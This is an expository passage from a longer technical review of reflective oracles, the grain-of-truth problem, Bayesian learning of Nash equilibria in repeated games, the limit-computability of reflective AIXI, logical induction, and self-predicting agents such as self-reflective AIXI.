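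One objection to the reflective-oracle construction is that it assumes the coordination it should explain. Wyeth and colleagues raise the same objection to classical game theory, where it isn't clear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium. A Bayesian playing rock, paper, scissors who has seen an opponent usually choose rock would naturally choose paper instead of randomising evenly. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

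The objection is correct that Theorem 4.1 doesn't explain why rational agents end up in equilibrium. The agents have never met, yet each knows the other's odds exactly, even in Matching Pennies, where there is only one equilibrium to select. But the theorem does show that perfect reasoners can exist in the same world and be right about each other, which Binmore had doubted. Explaining how they come to be right requires agents that start out uncertain and learn.

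### Agents that have to learn about each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such agents in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's past actions. It has a prior over the other players' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best reply to its beliefs.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that play then approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which every player comes within a small amount ε of the best it could do against the others. Their key assumption was that each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. This makes each player's predictions converge on the truth, so its best reply to those predictions becomes nearly a best reply to its real opponents.

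The assumption is hard to satisfy because the other players are Bayesians too. Each plays a best reply to its own prior, so each player's prior has to include the best replies to the other players' priors. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to priors over that same class.

Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy with no set round, which cooperates until the opponent defects. If every possible opponent uses a strategy from this class, the best reply is to cooperate until the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on. This reply is also in the class, so the class contains its own best replies.

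Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. An agent that has defected might now benefit from cooperating again to win back a tit-for-tat player, and no strategy in the original class does that. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the new best reply to the class changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may again be missing. Adding that one changes the first player's beliefs, and the cycle repeats, so the class has to be a fixed point of this process.

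### Why the problem looked impossible

John Nachbar proved in 1997, and again in a 2005 paper, that four reasonable-looking requirements on such a class conflict in many repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues list them as follows:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the actions.
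- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.
- **Purity:** every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only takes actions that the random strategy takes with more than some fixed probability.

Matching Pennies illustrates the conflict. By consistency and purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy for the matcher that is nearly a best reply to its beliefs. By symmetry, the class also contains the strategy that always makes the opposite move after the same history. Suppose the matcher plays the first strategy and the mismatcher plays the second. By learnability, the matcher comes to predict the mismatcher's moves, so it should win nearly every round. But it loses every round, because the mismatcher always makes the opposite move.

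The class of all strategies that an oracle machine can compute with one reflective oracle avoids the conflict because it violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues give an example of a strategy without a deterministic counterpart. The strategy uses a list of all the oracle machines. In round t, it queries the oracle about what the t-th machine would do, then does the opposite. If that machine is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that this strategy never takes in that round.

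Giving up the requirement that policies be deterministic seems a small concession. A Bayesian agent always has some deterministic best reply, but Nachbar's argument works only if that reply is in the class. An agent that queries the oracle randomises when actions tie. An opponent that runs the agent's policy with the action names swapped gets its own independent random answers, so it can no longer be sure of making the opposite move.

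Foster and Young prove their impossibility result differently, by adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each player's payoffs. A rational player in Matching Pennies randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs. After this change, exact equality has probability zero, so the players don't randomise. If they could predict each other, one of them would be passing up a certain win, so they must fail either to predict each other or to respond rationally.

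Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players can't have such payoffs. There are only countably many oracle machines, while the payoffs in Foster and Young's result can be arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can produce exact ties, because its completions of programs that sometimes loop affect each player's beliefs. This reply shows that the two results are compatible, but it doesn't extend the solution to Foster and Young's games, because the theory doesn't cover players whose payoffs no oracle machine can compute.

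### Known and unknown games

Leike and colleagues gave the first solution to the grain of truth problem for a large class. Each of their agents has a prior that gives positive probability to every environment in the reflective class. An oracle machine can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for such a prior, so environments that contain these agents are also in the class, and each agent's prior covers them. The agents can have different priors, and none needs to be more powerful than the others.

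Theorem 4.1 also extends to games with many steps. If all the agents know the game and each other's policies, there are policies that are optimal replies to each other, and oracle machines can compute them. These policies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each agent would act optimally even after moves that never happen.

For agents that know the game but not each other's strategies, Leike and colleagues claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three original authors, later wrote that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved this, and they supplied the proof. They build a strategy, ζ, that belongs to the reflective class and dominates every strategy in it. ζ is the analogue, for actions, of the reflective Solomonoff predictor. Each player uses ζ to predict every opponent and plays a best reply.

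With probability 1, play in any computable repeated game then eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players don't have to know their opponents' payoffs or that their opponents are Bayesian, though the latter was thought necessary in the 2016 paper. In repeated Matching Pennies, players that care almost only about the current round end up playing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian can never expect to gain by randomising.

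These agents still share an oracle, but they rely on it for less. From the first move in the 2015 construction, the oracle's answers reflect what the other agent will do. Here each agent starts with a broad mixture of strategies and learns which ones fit what it observes. This weakens the objection that the theory assumes coordination but doesn't remove it, because the agents' beliefs still depend on the same completions and the same random answers at ties.

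Bayes-optimal agents can fail to reach equilibrium if they also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues construct an example from Matching Pennies with the dogmatic priors described earlier. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither ever tries, because each is nearly certain that any other behaviour would lead to zero reward forever. Both priors contain a grain of truth, and each agent learns to predict what it sees, but it never learns the reward for actions it doesn't take.

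In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, players know their own payoffs, so they can't have false beliefs of this kind. Meulemans and colleagues report that when Kalai and Lehrer later dropped this assumption, they could guarantee only that agents respond optimally to beliefs their experience never contradicts.

Agents that explore by Thompson sampling do better. Leike and colleagues proved that in any multi-agent environment computable with the oracle, the probability that such an agent's policy is within ε of a best reply converges to 1. The agents don't need to know that other agents exist. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to one, because otherwise an agent could get stuck while drawing an environment. The resulting equilibrium is weaker than the one between fully informed agents, since an agent may still have wrong beliefs about situations that never arise.

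| What the agents know | How they choose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The game and each other's policies | Best reply | A subgame-perfect equilibrium exists (Leike and colleagues) |
| A repeated game, but not the others' strategies | Best reply to beliefs | Play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium (Wyeth and colleagues) |
| Neither the game nor the other agents | Best reply to beliefs | They may never reach equilibrium (Leike and colleagues) |
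| Neither the game nor the other agents | Thompson sampling | The chance that each is within ε of a best reply converges to 1 (Leike and colleagues) |

### An oracle for a single predictor

A reflective oracle answers questions about every oracle machine. Meulemans and colleagues propose a narrower oracle that answers questions about only one probability distribution, a universal mixture ρ that they call the reflective universal inductor. Each query specifies a string x, a bit b and a threshold p, and the question is whether ρ gives b a probability above p after x. The mixture ρ is a weighted average of all the machines that can use this same oracle, subject to one restriction described below.

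The definition is circular because ρ depends on what the machines do, and the machines may act on the oracle's answers about ρ. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle still exists. An agent that uses ρ to predict its world is then one of the machines in the mixture, or part of one, so its prior contains a grain of truth.

Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle doesn't have to supply output for programs that loop. The mixture ρ leaves their missing probability unassigned, as Solomonoff's original mixture does. Meulemans and colleagues also consider ρ closer to current practice in machine learning, where a system has one learned predictive model instead of access to the output probabilities of every program.

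The construction has two drawbacks. First, all the agents must use the same prior, because the prior is built into the oracle. This strengthens the objection that coordination is assumed, since the agents must share their initial beliefs as well as their oracle. Second, before outputting each bit, a machine must set, without consulting the oracle, a limit on how many queries it will make for that bit. This rules out optimal planning over an unlimited future.

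The agents therefore plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use ρ to predict their own actions after that. Suppose an agent plans ten steps ahead. Once ρ has learned to predict the agent's choices, its forecast for the later steps reflects ten-step planning, so the agent in effect plans about twenty steps ahead. This improves the agent's later choices, and as ρ learns to predict those too, the effective horizon keeps growing.

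### Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

The agents of Meulemans and colleagues follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. They treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents, so they can cooperate where the 2015 agent would defect.

The main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. As in the earlier game against a copy, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both agents care only about the current round. Each has some credence c that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's strategy as an independent draw from the same prior.

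Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. But when an agent decides to cooperate, its estimate of the chance that the other player cooperates rises by c, and the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent. The expected payoff from cooperating is therefore higher by 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates when c is above 1/2.

Suppose c starts at 0.1 and an independently drawn strategy has an even chance of matching the agent's move in each early round. A copy always matches, so each early match doubles the odds that the other player is a copy.

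| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Credence that the other is a copy | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | defect |
| 1 | 0.18 | defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | defect |
| 3 | 0.47 | defect |
| 4 | 0.64 | cooperate |

Both agents start cooperating in the fifth round, and since their moves keep matching, they never stop. Causal agents with the same prior would defect in every round.

The result depends on the prior. If the prior gave a weight of 0.2 to strategies that always defect, those strategies would explain a long run of mutual defection so well that an agent's credence that it faces a copy of itself could never rise above 0.36, and the agents would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours cooperation, because a world with two copies of one agent takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity.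 If the prior instead treats an agent's own strategy and the other players' strategies as independent, the agents behave like ordinary Bayesian ones, and Kalai and Lehrer's result applies.

These agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including what it infers from its own actions, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Such an equilibrium allows mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which no Nash equilibrium does. Each agent believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself, and since both cooperate, neither observes anything that contradicts this belief.

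But an agent of this kind can also keep a false belief that the other player is a copy, because nothing it sees contradicts the belief. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.6 that the other player is a copy, but the other player is a simple program that always cooperates. The agent cooperates in the first round, the moves match, and its credence rises. It cooperates forever and gets 2 per round, although it could get 3 by defecting. A causal agent would defect at once and get 3, but against a copy it would get 1 per round instead of 2. Which agent does better depends on how often the other players are copies, and an agent that always cooperates never learns how often that is.

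## How close can a real computation come, and what does the ideal leave out?

The existence proof for reflective oracles uses a fixed-point theorem that gives no method for finding the fixed point. But if only finitely many queries matter, a program can find the oracle's answers by solving a game.

### From a game to an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in Theorem 5.1 for any set of n queries that is closed and bounded. A set is closed if its machines only make queries that are also in the set, and bounded if no machine makes more than some fixed number B of oracle calls. The proof constructs a game with n(2B + 1) players, each of whom plays 0 or 1. In every Nash equilibrium, the first n players' probabilities of playing 1 are valid probabilities for the oracle's answers to the n queries.

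These first n are the main players, one for each query (M, p). A main player gets p for playing 0. Its average payoff for playing 1 is the probability that M outputs 1. In equilibrium, it therefore plays 1 for certain if that probability is above p and 0 for certain if that probability is below p, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires.

M's behaviour depends on the oracle's answers, which copy players supply in the game. Each main player has B copies, one for each call a machine might make. It also has B auxiliary players, whose payoffs force the copies to play 1 with the same probability as the main player.

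The liar machine, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about it, involves one query and one call. That makes three players:

| Player | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Main | 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if the copy plays 0, and nothing if the copy plays 1 |
| Copy | 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 if its action matches the main player's and the copy's action doesn't, otherwise 0 |

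Let x be the probability that the main player plays 1, and y the probability that the copy does. The auxiliary player gets (1 − x)y on average for playing 0 and x(1 − y) for playing 1, so it gets y − x more by playing 0. If y were greater than x, the auxiliary player would play 0 and the copy would match it, so y would be 0, which is not greater than x. If y were less than x, both would play 1, so y would be 1, which is not less than x. Therefore y equals x.

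The main player therefore gets 1 − x for playing 1 and 1/2 for playing 0. These are the liar machine's conditions again, so x must be 1/2.

The copy is necessary because a player in equilibrium compares its actions while everything else stays fixed. If the main player's own action represented the oracle's answer, playing 1 would always give a payoff of 0. So the main player would always play 0, and the oracle's answer would be wrong.

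It takes five players to represent the machine that queries the oracle about itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. In equilibrium, the main player plays 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2. This number is irrational, so a program can't write it out in full, but it can calculate it to any number of digits.

Worlds with a few agents can meet the theorem's conditions. Two agents playing Matching Pennies generate two queries, and each agent's machine E runs the other agent's program twice, so the theorem produces a game with ten players. But no finite set of queries is enough for a learning agent that needs ever finer estimates of a probability, because each new threshold is a new query. A finite set is also not enough for an agent with a prior over all oracle machines, because that prior includes machines that can make any query.

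### A search that eventually settles

Leike and colleagues describe an ordinary program that handles all the queries at once. Its estimates converge on a complete reflective oracle, so that oracle is limit-computable.

The program lists all possible queries and works in stages. At stage k it looks for a table of answers to the first k queries, in which every probability is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. To test a table, it runs each machine for k steps, using the table to answer the machine's queries. It leaves out runs that take longer than k steps or make a query further down the list, and it allows for rounding errors in the table. The remaining runs give a minimum probability for each output. The table fails if these minimums are high enough to determine an answer that differs from the table's.

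If a table passes, the program extends it by adding an answer to the next query, and may adjust each old answer by up to 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If no extension passes, the program backtracks to an earlier stage and tries a different table there.

The search never runs out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and its answers, suitably rounded, pass the test at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program can revise its choice for that stage only finitely many times. Every answer therefore converges, and the limits form a reflective oracle.

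The program can take a long time to correct a wrong guess. Suppose the liar machine's query is first on the list, the machine takes 20 steps to run, and the program's first guess is that the oracle always answers 0. For 19 stages no test can detect the mistake, because the machine has not finished running. The program can adjust the guess by up to 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, but these adjustments add up to less than the 1/2 it needs. At stage 20 every table that grew out of the first guess fails, and the program has to exhaust them all before it returns to stage 1. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible tables at stage 20, although earlier tests rule out many of them.

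No program can calculate in general how long the search must run before its guesses are nearly right. If one could, a liar machine could use it to calculate the oracle's probabilities, which leads to the same contradiction as deciding halting did. So although the guesses converge, the search is not a usable algorithm. Someone who stops it after a billion steps has no general way to tell whether the resulting table is nearly right or still contains mistakes like the one about the liar machine.

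The oracle the search finds also depends on the order in which it tries possibilities. If the agreeing machine's query is first on the list, the search can end with an oracle that always answers that query with whichever value, 0 or 1, the search tried first. Two agents running separate searches would have to use the same list and the same order, or they might converge on different oracles.

Wyeth and colleagues extended the search to machines with more than two possible outputs and added further tests. For each symbol, the answers may switch from 1 to 0 only once as the threshold rises, and at most one threshold may have a random answer. The program also adds up each symbol's highest threshold with the answer 1, and this total must be no more than one. The same sum for the lowest thresholds with the answer 0 must be at least one. These tests exclude the earlier example of an oracle that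 treats a, b and c as if each had probability 0.9. If the table contained the threshold 0.75 for each symbol, the answers there would all be 1, and the first total would be 2.25. As the table gains more thresholds, both totals approach one, so the completed probabilities add up to one.

With such an oracle, everything an oracle machine computes is also limit-computable, including the equilibrium strategies that Leike and colleagues found for known games and the Thompson samplers that learn to play unknown ones.

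### Comparison with AIXI

AIXI's exact choices are even harder to compute. The hierarchy of halting oracles measures how much harder. A first-level oracle decides whether ordinary programs halt, and a program with access to one can calculate anything limit-computable to any accuracy. The table combines the upper bounds that Leike and Hutter proved for AIXI with the result for its reflective version.

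| Agent | Level of halting oracle that is enough |
| --- | --- |
| AIXI with Hutter's original definition of long-run reward | third |
| The same agent, if it only has to come within a small margin of the best action | second |
| AIXI with a revised definition of long-run reward | second |
| The same agent, with a small margin | first |
| AIXI with a limit-computable reflective oracle | first |

The original definition is harder because it considers only futures in which the world never stops producing observations. Leike and Hutter proved that the first level is not enough under this definition, even with a margin.

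The reflective agent needs no margin because it can choose at random between tied actions. AIXI must pick one, so a program approximating it may switch back and forth forever. A program approximating the reflective agent only has to converge on the probability of choosing each action.

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because an ordinary program can't even approach a harder ideal, which would therefore be useless as a guide to practical research. Wyeth and Hutter go further and think that reflective AIXI suggests an effective way to approximate AIXI. That seems optimistic. A computer could approach the ideal in the limit by running the search, but the search has no known rate of convergence and would be hopelessly slow, so a practical approximation would need a different method.

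### A world without oracles

In a July 2015 talk, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged that the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles. They added that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. A program's output is a mathematical fact, but a real reasoner may have to guess it even when it has the program's code.

The lack of oracles in nature is a problem for the agent, which can't make its choices without one, but not for its hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the convergence results should still hold in a world that never consults an oracle, provided that the world belongs to the reflective class, which includes every computable world.

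Wyeth and colleagues also suggest, more loosely, that a reflective oracle could model how people stop reasoning about each other's reasoning. People have limited time to think, so any chain of "I think that you think that I think" has to stop somewhere. They think the limit-computable oracle makes this interpretation "at least distantly plausible".

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano defend the idealisation on different grounds. Real agents have limited computing power, and they are also part of the world they reason about. Studying an agent that is part of its world but has unlimited computing power might help to show which difficulties come from each feature.

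### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical induction is the best-known theory of the kind of uncertainty that the oracle removes. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an ordinary program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising these probabilities. The statements can be about famous conjectures, the outputs of long computations or the program's own probabilities.

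*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction through a stock market. Each sentence is a stock that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the program gives a sentence a probability of 50%, anyone can buy the stock from it or sell the stock to it for 50 cents. The program is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

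For example, suppose each sentence in a series states that some distant digit of π is a 7. The digits are too far away to calculate in time, and no fast method can find a pattern in them. If the program kept pricing these sentences at 20 cents, a trader could sell them all and make about 10 cents on each, on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, which corresponds to a probability of 10%, a sensible estimate for someone who can't calculate the digit.

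The same reasoning applies to a version of the liar paradox in which each day has a sentence stating that its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the price were 30 cents, the sentence would be true, and a trader could buy it and collect a dollar. If the price were 70 cents, it would be false, and a trader could sell it. So the price has to approach 50 cents, just as a reflective oracle has to answer the liar machine's query with probability 1/2.

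A reflective oracle gives correct probabilities from the start, but no program can compute it. A logical inductor is a program, but its beliefs become reliable only in the long run and may be poor at any particular time. It is also slow. Wyeth remarks that the best current proposals for assigning probabilities to uncertain computations outperform every polynomial-time method but take exponential time.

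Logical induction models a real reasoner's beliefs about mathematics better than the 2015 theory of reflective oracles does. It doesn't replace that theory, because it is a theory of belief and doesn't determine what an agent should do or which equilibrium several agents will reach.

### Stronger, weaker and slower reasoners

All the agents in the 2015 construction have the same oracle. Wyeth considers this a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. A weaker agent is easy to include, because an oracle machine can run an ordinary program that makes no queries. A stronger agent, such as one that can decide whether any machine with the reflective oracle halts, can't be part of any world program. An agent that met one couldn't model it exactly, just as AIXI can't exactly model a second AIXI.

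The theory also omits everything that agents do because their computing power is limited. A person uses a calculator or makes notes on paper because some calculations are too hard to do in one's head. Wyeth credits Demski with observing that an agent like AIXI would have no reason to do either. Wyeth tried to model a more realistic agent by having a version of AIXI send a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but gave up because AIXI's computing power left little of interest to study.

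For the same reason, the agent has nothing to gain from thinking faster. Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computation the serious limitation of reflective AIXI. They say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly makes itself more capable.

Some decision problems become pointless under this idealisation. Soares describes a box from which an agent may take one prize, or all ten if it can solve a very hard computational puzzle. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Soares argues that AIXI can't understand this danger because it doesn't know that it runs on hardware. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn which of them preceded the destruction of the prizes. Even so, the example is about the resources used in thinking,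 and a perfect Bayesian reasoner is assumed to use none.

### A theory of nothing?

More generally, Wyeth worries that a theory of agents that are part of their world and also have unlimited computing power might be a "theory of nothing". If the universe has limited computing power, so does every agent inside it.

Giving real agents more and more computing power may not bring them closer to the reflective ideal, because, as Wyeth warns, the limit may depend on how the power grows. Suppose two deterministic programs play Matching Pennies, and one has enough time to simulate the other and so wins every round. If we keep increasing both programs' time but always give the simulating program more, it keeps winning. Play then never approaches the equilibrium that corresponds to the reflective ideal, in which each side wins half the time.

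Wyeth answers the worry by arguing that some problems of being part of the world don't seem to depend on computing limits, so they can be studied separately with an idealised theory. For instance, the world can damage an agent's code however fast the agent thinks. An agent's choices can also be evidence about other agents like it, and an agent may have to work out which of several observers it is. This answer is convincing for the problems Wyeth lists, but it implies that problems such as the overheating box need a different theory.

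### When the world can alter the agent

In the earlier example of the robot at the nuclear disaster site, suppose cleaning a radioactive room is worth 1, but half the time the radiation makes the robot break something instead, which is worth 0. Staying in the corridor is worth 0.6. AIXI values the room at 1 because it assumes it will carry out its plan. Its record includes breaking things on earlier visits, but it treats breaking them as an action it doesn't have to repeat.

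Wyeth and Hutter devised one remedy, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, this agent recalculates what its program chose at each earlier step. It can then compare those choices with what actually happened and treat any difference as an effect of the world.

Wyeth's later proposal, self-reflective AIXI, doesn't need this extra step. It uses reflective Solomonoff induction to predict the whole sequence of its actions and observations. It values an action by the total reward it expects given its history and that action. It chooses only the current action and predicts its later ones. The robot has seen that it breaks something on half its visits, so it values the room at 0.5 and stays in the corridor.

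If oracle machines can simulate the environment, the agent's program, and the process that corrupts its actions, the agent's predictions converge on the truth along the path it actually follows. If the corruption also gives every action at least some fixed positive probability at every step, the agent sees the results of every action often enough for its choices to become nearly optimal. Wyeth admits that this assumption makes the agent explore without having to choose to.

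Self-reflective AIXI still has trouble with one kind of damage, a fault that always swaps two actions. The agent selects the action it wants and gets the other, whereas hardened AIXI would learn to compensate. Wyeth finds this acceptable, on the view that a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to take if it is in control.

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their own actions. They consider these agents a useful model of present-day AI agents built on foundation models, which predict actions and observations together. The comparison applies to what such systems predict, but a trained model has no oracle and is not guaranteed to give positive probability to what other agents will do.

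### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later actions can also doubt itself when it shouldn't. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, in which an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown, which would be much worse than staying put.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.8 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that plans ahead decides to jump in and swim, and expects to get 1. Self-reflective AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If it thinks it will swim with probability 0.7, it expects only 0.7 from jumping, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

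We could remove this doubt by making the agent plan all its actions in advance, but then it would go back into the radioactive rooms. Treating their future behaviour as uncertain helps the robot but hurts the swimmer. Wyeth thinks some such trade-off may be unavoidable.

Self-AIXI, a related agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has separate models of its own behaviour and its environment. They argued that it comes to act optimally if its self-model includes the agent's own policy among those it considers, but they gave no example of such a self-model. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct one. Catt and colleagues' argument also required a technical condition that, in the island example, amounts to the agent already knowing it would swim. Wyeth objects that this practically assumes the conclusion.

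Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a simpler one, self-trust. An agent that predicts its own later choices exactly, including those in situations it never reaches, acts optimally. Wyeth's theorem was meant to show that near-certainty is almost as good. Suppose the world is deterministic and the agent assigns credence of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that combines the true world with its own decision rule. Wyeth claimed that if δ is small enough, the agent's expected reward is as close as we like to the best possible.

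Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The proof assumed that the agent's estimates were accurate enough even for actions it doesn't take, but those estimates can be too low.

Suppose the swimmer is 99.9% certain that it will follow its own decision rule, and that this rule selects staying. That hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so the agent can evaluate a jump using only the hypotheses that hold the remaining 0.1% of its credence. If under those hypotheses it would sink, jumping appears to be worth nothing. The agent then stays and misses the better outcome, even though it was almost certain about its own behaviour. Because it acted as it predicted, it never has a reason to lose its trust in itself. Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles, which are specially chosen reflective oracles, might repair the theorem.

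It is also unclear what would happen if self-reflective AIXI read its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action and give the others probabilities close to zero. Those probabilities would never reach zero, because its prior gives every finite history positive probability, so the agent could still calculate a value for each action. But its estimates for the actions it expected not to take would depend on hypotheses it had almost ruled out, as the swimmer's do.
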